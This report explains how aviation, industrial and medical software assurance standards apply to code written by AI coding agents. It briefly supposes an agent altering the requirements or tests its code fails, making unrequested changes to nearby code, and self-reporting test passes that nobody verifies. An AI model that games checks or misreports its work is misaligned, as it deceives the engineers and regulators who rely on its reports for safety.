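# AI-written code under software assurance standards for safety-critical systems

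## What do safety standards demand of software, and why?

Software assurance is the set of planned activities and evidence that justify confidence that a program meets its requirements and does nothing else that is harmful. Manufacturers carry it out under published standards, mainly DO-178C for airborne software, IEC 61508 for industrial protection systems, ISO 26262 for road vehicles and IEC 62304 for medical devices. These standards were written with human programmers and predictable tools in mind. Coding agents now write requirements, code and tests, and it is an open question whether the evidence the standards require justifies the same confidence when an agent has produced it.

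A coding agent is a language model with tools. It reads a project's files, plans a change, edits the code, runs the compiler and the tests, looks at the output and tries again, over many steps, without a human directing each one. Autocomplete only proposes the next few lines, which the programmer accepts or rejects. A conventional code generator translates a formal model, such as a control diagram, into code by fixed rules, so the same model yields the same code and an engineer can study the rules. An agent usually starts from prose, which leaves room for interpretation, and two runs on the same instruction may produce different programs. An agent with enough access can also alter the requirement or the test that its code fails to meet. The development team decides how much an agent may do without a human's approval, which is called its autonomy. The product is still conventional software,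 with no AI running on the aircraft or in the infusion pump.

### Why testing is not enough

Hardware fails because parts wear out, overheat or break, but software does not fail in these ways. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) explained that a fault in a program is a design fault, present from the start of the system's life. Engineers call such faults systematic. Every copy of the program has the same fault, so running it on a second computer gives no protection, because the same input triggers the fault in both. During a flight or in a chemical plant, the program's inputs arrive in no fixed order, so the moment when one of them triggers the fault looks random, and it makes sense to speak of a failure rate.

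Testing could in principle measure that rate, but the required rate is so low that measuring it is difficult. For catastrophic aircraft failures, the accepted limit is one in 10⁹ flight hours. *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software* (Rushby, 2011) explains where this figure comes from. Suppose 100 aircraft of one type each fly 3,000 hours a year for 33 years, which is about 10⁷ hours in total. Suppose also that each aircraft has ten systems, and each system can fail catastrophically in ten ways. If the designers want none of these 100 failures to happen in the life of the fleet, each one may occur no more than about once in 10⁹ hours.

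A system that only just meets the target would fail on average once in 10⁹ hours, or about 114,000 years of continuous operation. Demonstrating by failure-free testing that a system meets the target takes even longer. If failures arrive at a constant rate λ, the chance of seeing none in t hours is e^(−λt). To rule out a rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour or worse with 95% confidence, a tester needs that chance to fall to 0.05, which takes about 3 × 10⁹ failure-free hours, or some 342,000 years. Testing many copies at once shortens the wait, but not enough. Butler and Finelli used a slightly stricter target, a 10⁻⁹ chance of failure in a ten-hour mission, and calculated that testing would take 114,155 years with ten copies and 114 years with ten thousand.

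Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, treated the same problem as one about belief. On their analysis, an observer who has no prior opinion of a program and watches it run for t₀ hours without failure should give it a probability of t₀/(t₀ + t) of surviving another t hours. After 1,000 hours without failure, the program has a 99% chance of completing a ten-hour flight without failure, but only a one-in-a-million chance of running another 10⁹ hours without failure. Raising that second probability to 50% would require 10⁹ hours of testing without failure. A strong prior belief in the program would shorten the test, but the grounds for that belief must come from outside the test.

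Finding and fixing bugs is unlikely to close the gap in a practical amount of time. Butler and Finelli used data from an earlier experiment, in which the failure probability of one program fell from 0.98 per input to below 0.001 over six successive bug removals. They extended the trend to a program that runs ten times a second, as flight control software does. Testers would have to remove 23 bugs, and the last one alone would take about 340,000 years to appear. Littlewood and Strigini add that most models of this kind assume every repair works, whereas a real repair may introduce a new fault, possibly a worse one.

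Testing takes much less time for systems that seldom have to act. For a program that receives one input a month, with a test rig that needs a tenth of a second per input, Butler and Finelli's formula gives 16 days. Computers have also become far faster. Looking back at their earlier paper, Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, accepted that engineers can now simulate very long test campaigns. But other doubts then become more important, chiefly whether the test oracle, which determines the correct result of each test, is right, because even a billion passes prove little if it is wrong.

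### From a hazard to a body of evidence

Nobody can directly measure the very low failure rates required of safety-critical software, so the standards call instead for evidence of how people specified, built and checked it. They call for more evidence where a failure would do more harm.

In aviation, safety analysis starts with the aircraft rather than the program. In Rushby's example, a system that automatically detects and suppresses fires in the cargo hold reduces that hazard but introduces others, because it may fail to act or may act when there is no fire. Safety engineers list the ways each function can fail and classify each failure by its effect on the aircraft and the people in it: catastrophic, hazardous, major, minor or none. The class sets the integrity level, the general term used here for a grade that determines how rigorous assurance must be. In aviation this is the development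 assurance level, or DAL, which runs from A for software whose failure could be catastrophic down to E for software whose failure would have no safety effect. Makers do the safety analysis under a companion document, ARP4754B. LDRA's *DO 178C Technical Briefing v2.1*, a test-tool vendor's guide, describes an analysis done before development, with the resulting levels then passed down to the hardware and software of each subsystem. Because the level depends on what the function could do to the aircraft, it would be the same whether a novice programmer, an expert or an agent wrote the code.

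DO-178C applies once the system engineers have handed requirements to the software team. The team writes high-level requirements, which state what the software must do (for example, sound the alarm within a set number of seconds of two detectors reporting smoke). It then develops an architecture and low-level requirements, which are detailed enough for a programmer to write code directly from them. Reviewers check each layer against the one above. Testers derive their tests from the requirements rather than from the code, then measure structural coverage, which shows which parts of the code those tests exercised. The team records two-way links between requirements, code, tests and results, so an assessor can trace any line of code to the requirement it serves. If the design work produces a requirement that doesn't trace to a higher-level one, the team must send it back to the system level,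 where safety engineers consider how it could affect the aircraft.

Developers produce the evidence, and others judge it. *Design Dimensions for Software Certification* (2019) describes evaluators who examine the product at four stages of development and certification authorities who oversee the evaluators. In the United States, designated engineering representatives, who work for the manufacturers but are approved by the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), do much of the evaluation. Rushby concedes that this can look like a conflict of interest. The defence is that an insider knows the system better than an outsider, and that the FAA could not otherwise find enough people.

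DO-178C requires a large body of evidence. The FAA's *DO-178B/C Differences Tool* (2014) lists 22 kinds of record, from plans and requirements to problem reports and trace data, and ten tables of objectives, five of them about verification. The number of objectives depends on the level, and Level E has none. Rapita Systems, another tool vendor, and Umer (2025), in *A Practical Implementation of Customized Scrum-Based Agile Framework in Aerospace Software Development*, give the same counts for the other levels: 71 at Level A, 69 at B, 62 at C and 26 at D. Older texts give 66, 65, 57 and 28, which are the counts for the previous edition, DO-178B.

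Levels A and B thus differ by only two objectives. One is a demanding coverage criterion called MC/DC, and the other is a check on compiler-added machine code that cannot be traced to any source line. The levels differ more in how many objectives require independence, meaning verification by someone other than the item's author. Published counts of these objectives vary slightly. Rapita lists 33 at Level A, 21 at B, 8 at C and 5 at D.

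### Four standards and their legal force

IEC 61508 starts from risk reduction. It covers functional safety, which is the part of overall safety that depends on control and protection systems working correctly, according to the definition reproduced in *Functional Safety and AI technologies* (Egawa and Mariani, 2022). Suppose a reactor vessel would burst once in ten years without protection, and the operator can tolerate a burst once in 50,000 years. The shutdown system must then cut the risk by a factor of 5,000, so it may fail on at most one demand in 5,000. This requirement falls within safety integrity level (SIL) 3, which covers the range between one failure in 1,000 demands and one in 10,000. SIL 1 is the lowest level and SIL 4 the highest. For functions that work continuously, the SIL 4 range extends down to 10⁻⁹ dangerous failures per hour.

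These figures apply to the whole safety function. For software, IEC 61508 has tables that grade techniques at each SIL as highly recommended, recommended, not recommended, or with no recommendation either way. A developer who leaves out a highly recommended technique, or uses one that is not recommended, has to justify the choice. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* points out that Part 3 of the standard highly recommends probabilistic testing for validation at SIL 4, even though Part 7 acknowledges how hard it is to demonstrate ultra-high reliability that way.

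| Standard | Field | Levels | What sets the level | How the demands grow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DO-178C | Airborne software | DAL E (lowest) to A | Worst effect of a failure on the aircraft and its occupants | More objectives, and more of them with independence |
| IEC 61508 | Industrial control and protection, and the basis for several sector standards | SIL 1 (lowest) to 4 | Risk reduction that the safety function must deliver | Stronger recommendations for more techniques |
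| ISO 26262 | Road vehicles | ASIL A (lowest) to D | Severity of harm, exposure to the situation, and whether the driver could control it | Stronger recommendations for more methods |
| IEC 62304 | Medical device software | Class A (lowest) to C | Worst injury to which the software could contribute | More life-cycle tasks, with detailed design documents at Class C |

Grade A is the most demanding in aviation but the least demanding in cars and medical devices.

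None of the four standards is a law. Aviation law requires an aircraft to be airworthy, and *AMC 20-115D* (2017), guidance from the European Union's aviation safety agency (EASA), recognises DO-178C as an acceptable means of showing this for software, "but not the only means". The FAA has a harmonised circular. An applicant may propose another route, which must ensure an equivalent level of safety and needs EASA's approval. An applicant who uses DO-178C should satisfy every objective for the software's assigned level. IEC 61508 is voluntary in itself, but it has force because regulators treat it as good practice and contracts name it. ISO 26262 works in much the same way, mostly through what carmakers require of their suppliers. The US Food and Drug Administration recognises IEC 62304 as a consensus standard, so a manufacturer can declare conformity with it in a submission but does not have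 to.

A company that wants to build software in a new way, with agents for example, may propose another route, but Rushby explains that this option is hard to use. The applicant must show that the new method meets the intent of the objective it replaces, and for most objectives nobody has written the intent down. MC/DC, for example, appears to be a rule about thorough testing, but it also forces the team to write very detailed requirements and exposes code that no requirement accounts for. A substitute that provided only thorough testing would lose the other two effects, perhaps without anyone noticing.

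### Do the standards work?

The scheme has a logical gap between the failure rate it starts from and the evidence it ends with. The reviews, tests and records all concern correctness, and higher levels only require more of them. Why should more evidence of correctness mean a lower failure rate?

Rushby's answer, which builds on work by Littlewood, Strigini and others, is that the evidence bears on whether the software is perfect, in the sense that it will never suffer a safety failure however long it runs. Nobody can be sure of that, but one can hold it with some probability. In a simplified form,

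P(failure) ≤ P(imperfect) × P(failure, if imperfect).

Aviation in effect sets the second factor to 1 by cautiously assuming that imperfect software will fail. For Level A, the DO-178 objectives would then have to reduce the first factor to about 10⁻⁹. Rushby doubts that they do. From known incidents, he estimates that recent aircraft software fails at a rate of perhaps 10⁻⁷ per hour, or worse. He also thinks it plausible that the massive testing of complete systems, for which developers claim no certification credit, keeps the second factor below 10⁻³. That would put the first at about 10⁻⁴. Rushby offers these inputs only as rough guesses, but they suggest that the objectives alone may achieve far less than the official reasoning requires.

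There is little direct evidence that these standards work. Daniels (2014), in *The Efficacy of DO-178B*, found no public experimental data on how well that standard worked, 22 years after its publication, and none on the defect rates that its levels achieve. The closest thing he could cite was Andy German's 2003 report on static analysis of software for the C-130J transport aircraft, which found no significant difference in anomaly rates between Level A and Level B code. This is not very surprising, since few objectives separate the two levels. Static analysis also detects only some kinds of fault. Littlewood and Strigini's 2011 review found little hard evidence that the practices recommended by IEC 61508 improve the chances of success. They called it "astonishing" that the standard's users still could not agree on what following the practices for a given SIL proves about a system. In 2007,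 a committee of the US National Academies described claims of extraordinary dependability that rest on adherence to a process as unsubstantiated and "perhaps irresponsible".

A development process with a perfect record would not provide enough evidence either. Littlewood and Strigini showed in 1993 that if a method has succeeded on all n of its past projects, and nothing else is known about it, the expected chance of success on the next project is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Ten successes out of ten give about 92%, which is far below the confidence that a Level A function requires.

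Defenders of the standards point to a good safety record. Daniels counted more than 22,000 certified jet airliners in service and found no hull loss in passenger service that investigators had ascribed to software failure. In the slides for *Explaining Software Certification*, Rushby extends the point to trains and nuclear power, though "maybe not so well for medical devices". When a Lufthansa A320 ran off the end of the runway at Warsaw in 1993, its software did what the requirements specified, but the requirements were unsafe in those conditions. Rushby reports that essentially all known flight software failures stem from bad requirements and none from programming errors. So the standards, or something that goes along with them, seem very good at ensuring that code correctly implements its requirements.

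Daniels was writing before the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people. In both, a flight control function repeatedly pushed the nose down in response to a faulty sensor. The code did what its designers had specified. The errors were in the design of the function and in a hazard assessment that counted on pilots to respond quickly. The crashes therefore fit the older pattern, but it is no longer true that no airliner has been lost through its software in any sense. They also show how much depends on the hazard assessment, since understating a hazard can lower the assurance level required of everything built under it.

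Graydon and Holloway, in *Planning the Unplanned Experiment*, a NASA paper on how to test the standards, do not accept the argument that the safety record shows the standards work. Conformance and safety may occur together because something else, such as careful developers, causes both. Nobody has properly measured the correlation, and a standard that suited past systems may suit newer ones less well. The National Academies committee thought that avionics software's record was probably due in large part to the industry's safety culture, and that much of the benefit of DO-178B might come from the culture its strict requirements create. Rushby worried that if work were outsourced, a contractor without such a culture could meet the same objectives yet leave out whatever had been keeping aircraft safe.

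That worry applies almost unchanged to coding agents. The safety record results from a combination of standards, experienced engineers, cautious companies and close oversight, and nobody knows how much each contributes. An agent can produce every document that DO-178C lists. If the documents themselves provide most of the benefit, little is lost. But if much of it came from what people noticed while writing them, a complete set from an agent would be weaker evidence than the same set from an engineering team, and counting the objectives met would not reveal the difference.

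## Do aviation and industrial standards treat AI-written code differently?

Neither DO-178C nor IEC 61508-3, the software part of IEC 61508, has a separate rule for AI-written code. Both set requirements for the code, the process used to develop it and the evidence about it, and these apply whether an engineer or an agent wrote the code. Regulators have published a good deal on AI in recent years, but most of it concerns trained models that run inside the product. EASA's short statement on AI tools, made in September 2026, closely follows DO-178C's existing rule for other tools.

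### What applies whoever writes the code

DO-178C consists of objectives, activities that can satisfy them and descriptions of the evidence that shows they were met, as EASA notes in AMC 20-115D. A typical objective is that the source code complies with the low-level requirements. A reviewer can check this by comparing the code with the requirements, without knowing who wrote either. Engineers have long generated control software from models instead of writing it by hand, and a supplement to the standard, DO-331, covers that practice.

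Several of the standard's requirements still constrain a team that uses an agent. Before development begins, the applicant must describe its methods, languages and tools in a set of plans, and the certification authority reviews the main one. An applicant using an agent would have to declare it in that plan and explain which items the agent will write and how engineers will check them. The authority can then object before anyone has spent much money on the code.

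At Levels A, B and C the team must also write standards for its requirements, design and code, and reviewers check the code against them. The evidence for this check has to come from examining the code itself, so pasting the coding standard into an agent's instructions doesn't meet the objective.

Configuration control is more awkward because the team must record the versions of the tools in its development environment, but the supplier of a commercial agent may change the underlying model without notice. This is less serious than it looks, since the team must be able to rebuild the executable program from the stored source code, which requires the same compiler but not the same agent. A bigger risk is an agent with write access to requirements that the team has already reviewed and placed under change control. Any change to those requirements, however small, needs a record and an approval.

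IEC 61508 is more explicit about people. Part 1 requires everyone with safety life cycle responsibilities to be competent to carry them out, including in their training, technical knowledge, experience and qualifications. The European rail software standard EN 50128 and its successor, EN 50716, also list the competences for each role, including the implementer, who turns the design into code. An agent has no training record or qualifications in this sense. A developer could treat it as a tool and name the engineer who directs it as the implementer. That engineer would need the competence to judge the agent's code, which may be harder than writing it.

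Part 3 adds tables of techniques. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024), an unaltered national edition of the technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469, goes through these tables row by row. The rows on coding standards, for example, exclude dynamic objects and automatic type conversion, and limit the use of interrupts, pointers and recursion. Ordinary commercial software uses most of these features freely, and language models learned to program largely from such software. A team would therefore have to state the restrictions to the agent and then check its output with an analysis tool. The rows on modification require the team to analyse the impact of a change to validated software, then verify the changed module and any affected modules again. An agent reduces the effort of writing a change, but each change still requires the same checks.

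The standard also explains what the techniques are for, by listing in Annex C of Part 3 the properties that each phase should achieve. For the design, they include completeness and correctness with respect to the safety requirements, freedom from design faults, simplicity and understandability, predictable behaviour, and a form that people can verify and test. A developer may use a technique that is missing from the tables if it meets the same objectives, and can use these properties to argue that it does. Rushby's complaint about DO-178C, that nobody wrote down the intent behind most of its objectives, therefore applies less to IEC 61508. The property most at risk from an agent is probably understandability, because code can pass every test and still be needlessly hard to follow.

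The entry on AI fault correction in IEC 61508-3 concerns AI in running systems, not AI that writes code. The standard's table of software architecture techniques lists "artificial intelligence – fault correction", with no recommendation either way at SIL 1 and a grade of "not recommended" at SILs 2 to 4. Part 7 describes the technique as AI that forecasts and corrects faults in a working system. The entries on either side of it also concern running systems: graceful degradation, in which a system drops its less important functions after a fault, and dynamic reconfiguration, in which a system rearranges itself during operation. The entry would cover a plant controller that diagnosed and repaired itself, but not an agent that fixed a bug in the controller's source code before delivery. The same table lists automatic software generation as a separate technique. According to TR 5469, the entry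 on fault correction is under review for future editions.

### Rules for AI inside the product

In aviation, the clearest boundary between AI-written code and software that contains machine learning is in Issue 02 of EASA's Concept Paper, published in March 2024 as early guidance on machine learning. The paper divides an AI-based system into items that contain a trained model and "traditional" items that do not, and leaves the traditional items to existing guidance. Because this classification depends on what the software contains when it runs, conventional code written by an AI agent is a traditional item, and DO-178C applies to it.

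For supervised learning, in which models are trained on labelled examples, EASA said it would at first accept only applications with no DAL A or B items in the AI part. For models trained on unlabelled data, the limit was DAL D. Neither limit applies to conventional code written by an agent, so an agent could write source code for a Level A flight control function, but even a small trained model could not perform any part of that function. The treatment differs because engineers can read source code and compare it with its requirements, which they cannot do with the millions of numbers inside a neural network.

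ED-324, which SAE International publishes as ARP6983, will be the main industry standard for trained models in aircraft and air traffic systems. A joint committee of SAE and EUROCAE, two bodies that write aerospace standards, has worked on it since 2019. The committee's slides for an FAA meeting, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (SAE International and EUROCAE, 2025), list three features of current certification that machine learning disrupts: engineers work from knowledge, in the form of requirements and models; design is "done by humans for humans", so people can explain and audit it; and source code traces to functional requirements.

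The second feature is the closest these documents come to a statement about authorship, but it describes an assumption rather than a requirement. Conventional code written by an agent can keep the first and third features. It departs only partly from the second, because people can still read the design even though they no longer write it. The committee was concerned that people cannot directly understand a complex trained model, and agent-written code raises that concern only if nobody reads it.

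The first issue of ED-324 will cover only supervised models that stop learning before they enter service, and only up to DAL C. Progress has been slow. The first SAE ballot drew about 1,800 comments. In August 2025 the committee was aiming to publish in June 2026, but its page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, now lists the standard as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026. The standard's title has also narrowed, from "Aeronautical Products Implementing AI" in EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) to systems "implemented with Machine Learning". The committee's planned companion reports deal with human factors, information security, reinforcement learning and worked examples, and none of the listed titles concerns tools that write software.

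EASA is also writing its own rules. In November 2025 it published a proposal, NPA 2025-07, which it describes as detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the EU's AI Act. According to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, the proposal sets general standards for AI assurance, human factors and ethics in systems that assist people or work with them. The comment period closed in March 2026, and as of September EASA had not yet published its responses. A second proposal will adapt the general standards to particular fields of aviation.

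In June 2026, EASA (2026) released Proposed Issue 03 of the Concept Paper, which adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and "advanced automation", meaning operations in which the human user is remote or absent. Comments were due by 12 August. mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), an essay on the opening chapters, reports that the paper is not binding and that large language models fall within its scope. Coding agents run on such models, but the paper classifies AI by how much authority the user of an operational system, such as a pilot or an air traffic controller, hands over to it. A coding agent finishes its work before that user sees the product.

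It is less clear whether the proposed rules cover development tools, since an engineer using a coding agent is a person assisted by AI. 120magl's *How EASA is Building Trustworthy AI for Safer Skies*, a summary of the NPA on a website about drone rules, lists "AI verification tools without independent human checks" as excluded from the specifications. If that paraphrase is accurate, such tools could not be approved under the new specifications. The exclusion would also suggest that other AI tools could be covered, since there would otherwise be little reason to exclude this kind.

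EASA's planning documents do not settle whether AI tools fall under its AI rulemaking. *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, by David Waller, EASA's representative in Southeast Asia, shows AI tools as a strand of work separate from the rulemaking and the Concept Paper. But the agenda for EASA's August 2025 AI conference (EASA, 2025) puts a workshop on trustworthy AI tools under the same rulemaking task as the NPA.

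### EASA's September 2026 statement on tools

EASA gave a more direct answer in a paper for the directors general of civil aviation of Asia and the Pacific, who met in Kuala Lumpur in September. The relevant passage covers AI tools used by approved organisations, which are companies that a regulator has authorised to do work such as designing or maintaining aircraft. EASA (2026) wrote that tools whose outputs are "fully and independently verified" may not require qualification. An organisation that relies on a tool's output for safety-related work without such verification should have the tool qualified, with a rigour that matches the risk.

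DO-178C already has nearly the same rule. A tool needs qualification if the team uses it to eliminate, reduce or automate a required step and does not verify its output. EASA therefore extended an existing principle to AI tools and neither banned nor exempted them. The paper's stated purpose is to contribute to an international exchange of views. It is not a regulation, but it is useful evidence of how the agency would approach a real application.

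Suppose an agent writes a fuel-gauging function at Level B. Engineers review all of the code against the low-level requirements, and other engineers write and run the tests. Under EASA's principle, the agent may not need qualification, because people who did not write the code check all of it. If the agent instead reads the test results and reports that every test passed, and the team accepts the report, the agent would need qualification because no later step would catch a mistake. A team that reviewed only a sample of 10,000 lines written by an agent would also be relying on unverified output.

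The principle therefore favours agents that write code over agents that check it. It also limits how much a company can save, since an unqualified agent can do some of the writing but none of the verification. To save more, companies will have to qualify their agents, and a later section covers whether they can.

The word "fully" is also ambiguous at the lower levels. At Level D, DO-178C does not require anyone to review the source code, and the team only has to test the program against its high-level requirements. A team that does this has probably fully verified the agent's code on DO-178C's own terms, because it has done everything the level requires. EASA's wording could support a stricter reading, in which someone must review the code itself whenever an unqualified tool wrote it. Under that reading, AI-written code would face a requirement that human-written code does not, and the requirement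 would fall on the software whose failure does the least harm.

The US FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* notes interest in AI across aviation, "from offline applications to process control to on-aircraft autonomy". Development tools would count as offline applications, but the roadmap is a plan and sets no requirements for applicants.

### Where a coding agent fits in TR 5469

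For industrial systems, TR 5469 comes closest to answering this question. Its scope explicitly includes using AI to design and develop safety functions, as well as AI inside them. It is a technical report, so it gives guidance but sets no requirements, and it presents its classification scheme as an example. One of the scheme's two axes is the usage level, which describes how the AI relates to the safety function.

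| Usage level | Relation of the AI to the safety-related system | Illustration |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Runs in the system, where the function can make automated decisions using AI | A trained model that decides when to stop a machine |
| A2 | Runs in the system, but the function cannot make automated decisions using AI | Diagnostics |
| B1 | Takes part only in development, and the resulting function can make automated decisions | An agent that writes code for an automatic shutdown |
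| B2 | Takes part only in development, and the resulting function cannot make automated decisions | An agent that writes code for an operator's display |
| C | Stands outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly | A controller that changes how often the safety system has to act |
| D | Stands outside the safety function and cannot affect it | Software in an isolated partition |

A coding agent belongs at level B because it does not run as part of the system. Choosing between B1 and B2 is harder, but on a plain reading the choice depends on what the finished function does, as in the table, and not on how much freedom the agent had. An agent that suggests one line at a time and an agent that merges its own changes overnight would get the same level if they worked on the same shutdown function. Developers therefore cannot use the scheme to decide how closely to supervise an agent.

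The other axis is the technology class. AI technology is in Class I if people can develop and review it under existing functional safety standards, which then apply. It is in Class II if those standards are not enough but developers can identify additional methods that achieve the necessary properties. The developer then assembles a suitable set of requirements from the existing standards and additional verification. AI technology is in Class III if no such methods are available. According to the report, no adequate set of methods is known for this class at any usage level except D.

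TR 5469 gives the example of a neural network whose C++ libraries are Class I, while the deep learning model built on them is more likely to be Class II or III. A coding agent runs on a large language model, which is also a deep learning model, and nobody can write a specification for one and review it line by line as IEC 61508-3 expects. If that puts the agent in Class III, the scheme has no accepted way to use it in developing a safety function, even if the agent only writes the code for a display.

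That conclusion seems too strong, because it treats the agent as a component of the product. The report was written mainly with trained functions in mind. Its review of the tables in IEC 61508-3 repeatedly lists techniques as very difficult to apply to the model itself, including language subsets, coding standards and strongly typed languages. None of these is difficult to apply to the C code that an agent writes, because IEC 61508-3 was written for that kind of code. The standard has also never required a review of how a programmer thinks, and relies instead on competence and on checks of what the programmer produces.

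A more reasonable reading is that the class depends on how the developer checks the agent's output. If the developer puts all of it through the reviews, analysis and tests required for the relevant SIL, these serve as the additional methods that Class II calls for. If the developer relies on the output unchecked, safety depends on the model's own reliability, and Class III seems right until someone shows how to establish that reliability. This reading draws the same line as EASA, though the report does not state it explicitly.

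A footnote to the scheme also allows only offline learning, during development, at every level except D. A fixed version of a language model meets this condition. An agent that stores lessons between sessions may not, and neither may a service whose supplier replaces the model during the project. A developer could deal with this by using one version throughout and switching off the memory, if the supplier allows it.

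More specific guidance is being drafted. ELISA's *AI-based Tooling* (2026), slides from an open-source project on Linux in safety-critical systems, notes that the draft ISO 22440 includes an appendix on classifying and qualifying AI tools.

### Who answers for the code

The company seeking approval is responsible for the code. An applicant for a US type certificate, which approves an aircraft design, must show compliance with the applicable requirements and certify that it has complied. European rules require a similar declaration. The applicant is responsible to the regulator for the software even if a subcontractor or an AI agent wrote it. IEC 61508 similarly requires the organisation responsible for a safety system to appoint one or more people to take overall responsibility for it. The agent's supplier has no part in this unless it offers evidence for qualification, just as a compiler's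 supplier is not responsible for the programs compiled with it.

Responsibility is thus formally clear, but it is only useful if the people who hold it understand what they are signing. When an engineer has written the code, an assessor can ask that engineer why an alarm threshold is 40 and not 50. An agent will also answer, but its answer is newly generated text and may not describe what led to the choice. DO-178C addresses part of this problem by requiring the team to record the reason for any requirement that does not trace to a higher-level one. An agent can draft the reason, but a person at the company still has to judge whether it is sound.

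In its paper for the directors general, EASA warned that "simply placing a human 'in the loop' is not enough", and that the human role must be clear and workable. The warning concerned people who oversee AI in operation, such as pilots, but it applies to software engineers too. An engineer who approves several thousand generated lines in a day is as responsible for them as one who wrote them, but usually knows much less about them.

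## How do medical device software rules apply to AI-written code?

Medical device rules leave more to the manufacturer than aviation rules do. Unlike DO-178C, with its fixed objectives and independent verifiers, IEC 62304 sets tasks for each safety class but lets the manufacturer choose the methods, document formats and staff. It has no separate rule for AI-written code, so a manufacturer can start using a coding agent with little formal difficulty. However, the standard gives little guidance on how much evidence about the agent's code is enough.

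### What IEC 62304 requires at each class

The current classification rules come from the standard's 2015 amendment, IEC's *Medical device software* (2015). The manufacturer considers the worst case in which the software could contribute to a hazardous situation, then accounts for any protection outside the software. If the remaining risk is acceptable, the software is Class A. If it is not, the software is Class B when the possible harm is a non-serious injury, and Class C when it is death or serious injury. The outside protection can be hardware, such as a mechanical limiter, an independent software system or a health care procedure, and adding it can lower the software's class. The Johner Institute, a German consultancy, notes that the manufacturer must assume the software will fail when assigning a class. As with aviation's levels, the class therefore does not depend on who wrote the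 code.

| Task | Class A | Class B | Class C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Development plan, software requirements, system tests, release records | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Software architecture | No | Yes | Yes |
| Risk controls written into the software requirements | No | Yes | Yes |
| Verification of each software unit, and integration tests | No | Yes | Yes |
| Version control of tools that could affect the software | No | Yes | Yes |
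| Detailed design of each unit and its interfaces | No | No | Yes |
| Standards, methods and tools named in the plan | No | No | Yes |

A unit is the smallest part into which the manufacturer divides the program. According to LDRA (2023), companies in practice verify and test software of every class, and the class mostly affects how thoroughly they do it.

Under IEC 62304, the manufacturer chooses how to verify each software unit and sets the acceptance criteria. If it chooses testing, it must evaluate whether the tests are adequate. At Class C, the criteria must also cover matters such as fault handling, variable initialisation and boundary conditions. The standard sets no minimum structural coverage for any class, whereas DO-178C requires MC/DC at Level A. IEC 62304 also does not specify which part of the organisation performs each task, and nothing in that wording stops the same agent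 from writing and verifying a unit. But the record of each system test must identify the person responsible for running it.

Some of the planning clauses fit a coding agent quite well, although their drafters had compilers and build scripts in mind. At Class C the plan must name the development tools, which would include the agent. At Classes B and C the manufacturer must control the versions of any tools and settings that could affect the software. It must also identify the kinds of defect that its programming technology tends to introduce, and document evidence that they do not create unacceptable risk. For an agent, these defects might include calls to nonexistent functions and unrequested changes to neighbouring code.

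IEC 62304 ties software to patient safety by requiring manufacturers to follow ISO 14971, the risk management standard for medical devices. The manufacturer identifies hazards, estimates the risks, chooses controls and checks that they work. If Class B or C software provides one of these controls, the control becomes a software requirement. The records must then connect the hazardous situation to the part of the software involved, the possible cause, the control and the evidence that the control works. These links matter more when an agent maintains the code. An engineer can use them to see that an ordinary-looking line is there to prevent an overdose, which may not be obvious from the code.

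### A second edition with two levels

The next edition of IEC 62304 would replace the three classes with two "process rigour levels". In *What to expect in the next revision of IEC 62304* (Kaestner and Furlong), Christian Kaestner, one of the drafters, equates Level I roughly with Class A and Level II with Classes B and C together. Software would qualify for Level I if it was very unlikely to contribute to harm or if the harm would be negligible, though the wording may change. Manufacturers of Class B software could then face tasks that now apply only to Class C. The Johner Institute reports that German experts have discussed letting manufacturers keep something like the distinction between Classes B and C within Level II by describing it in their development plans.

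Two of the proposed additions would affect agents directly. The draft requires static code review at Level II, and at both levels the manufacturer would have to document how independent its verification is. The slides do not define static code review, so it is unclear whether an analysis tool could do it or a person would have to read the code. Documenting the level of independence is a weaker requirement than meeting a particular level, but a manufacturer whose agent checked its own work would have to record that, and an assessor could question it.

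Another change might loosen control over agents. The present wording covers any tool that could affect the software. In Jama Software's *IEC 62304 Edition 2*, Kaestner writes that manufacturers will instead have to control whatever they need to recreate the software, such as the compiler, test tools and source code, which would probably leave out the agent. The draft has a requirement on planning for AI, but Jama says the standard deliberately gives AI a small role. IntuitionLabs, a software vendor, reports that the July 2026 working draft puts its AI guidance in an annex that adds no mandatory requirements.

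None of this will apply soon. An earlier attempt at a second edition stalled because the parties could not agree, and the first committee draft of the current attempt drew nearly 1,500 comments in 2025. In July 2026 the Johner Institute expected a second committee draft within weeks, a final draft no earlier than 2028 and publication perhaps in 2029. Critical Software, another vendor, puts the start of the final draft stage in May 2026. This is probably a mistake, because the project's entry in a Serbian register, ISS's *Health software*, lists 29 May 2026 as a date for a committee draft.

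### What the US rules cover

In the United States, the legal duty comes from the quality system regulation, 21 CFR Part 820, not from IEC 62304. On 2 February 2026, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) replaced most of the regulation's text with a reference to ISO 13485, the international standard for quality management of medical devices. Duties equivalent to the old regulation's design controls are now in the standard's design and development clause, which covers planning, inputs, outputs, review, verification, validation, transfer to production and changes. These duties apply to the device's software whether an engineer or an agent wrote it. The manufacturer must be able to show that the design outputs, including code, meet the design inputs.

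A manufacturer seeking FDA's permission to sell a device submits documents about the device's software. FDA's 2023 guidance on these submissions has two documentation levels, Basic and Enhanced, which replaced three older "levels of concern". Enhanced documentation is for devices whose software could cause death or serious injury if it failed. FDA assesses this possible harm without considering any risk controls, whereas IEC 62304 considers controls outside the software. A pump with a good mechanical limiter might therefore have Class B software and still need Enhanced documentation. At either level, the manufacturer describes the software, its risks, requirements, architecture and tests. Enhanced submissions add the detailed design and more of the test evidence. FDA does not normally ask for the source code, so its reviewers mostly judge AI-written code by the manufacturer's documentation.

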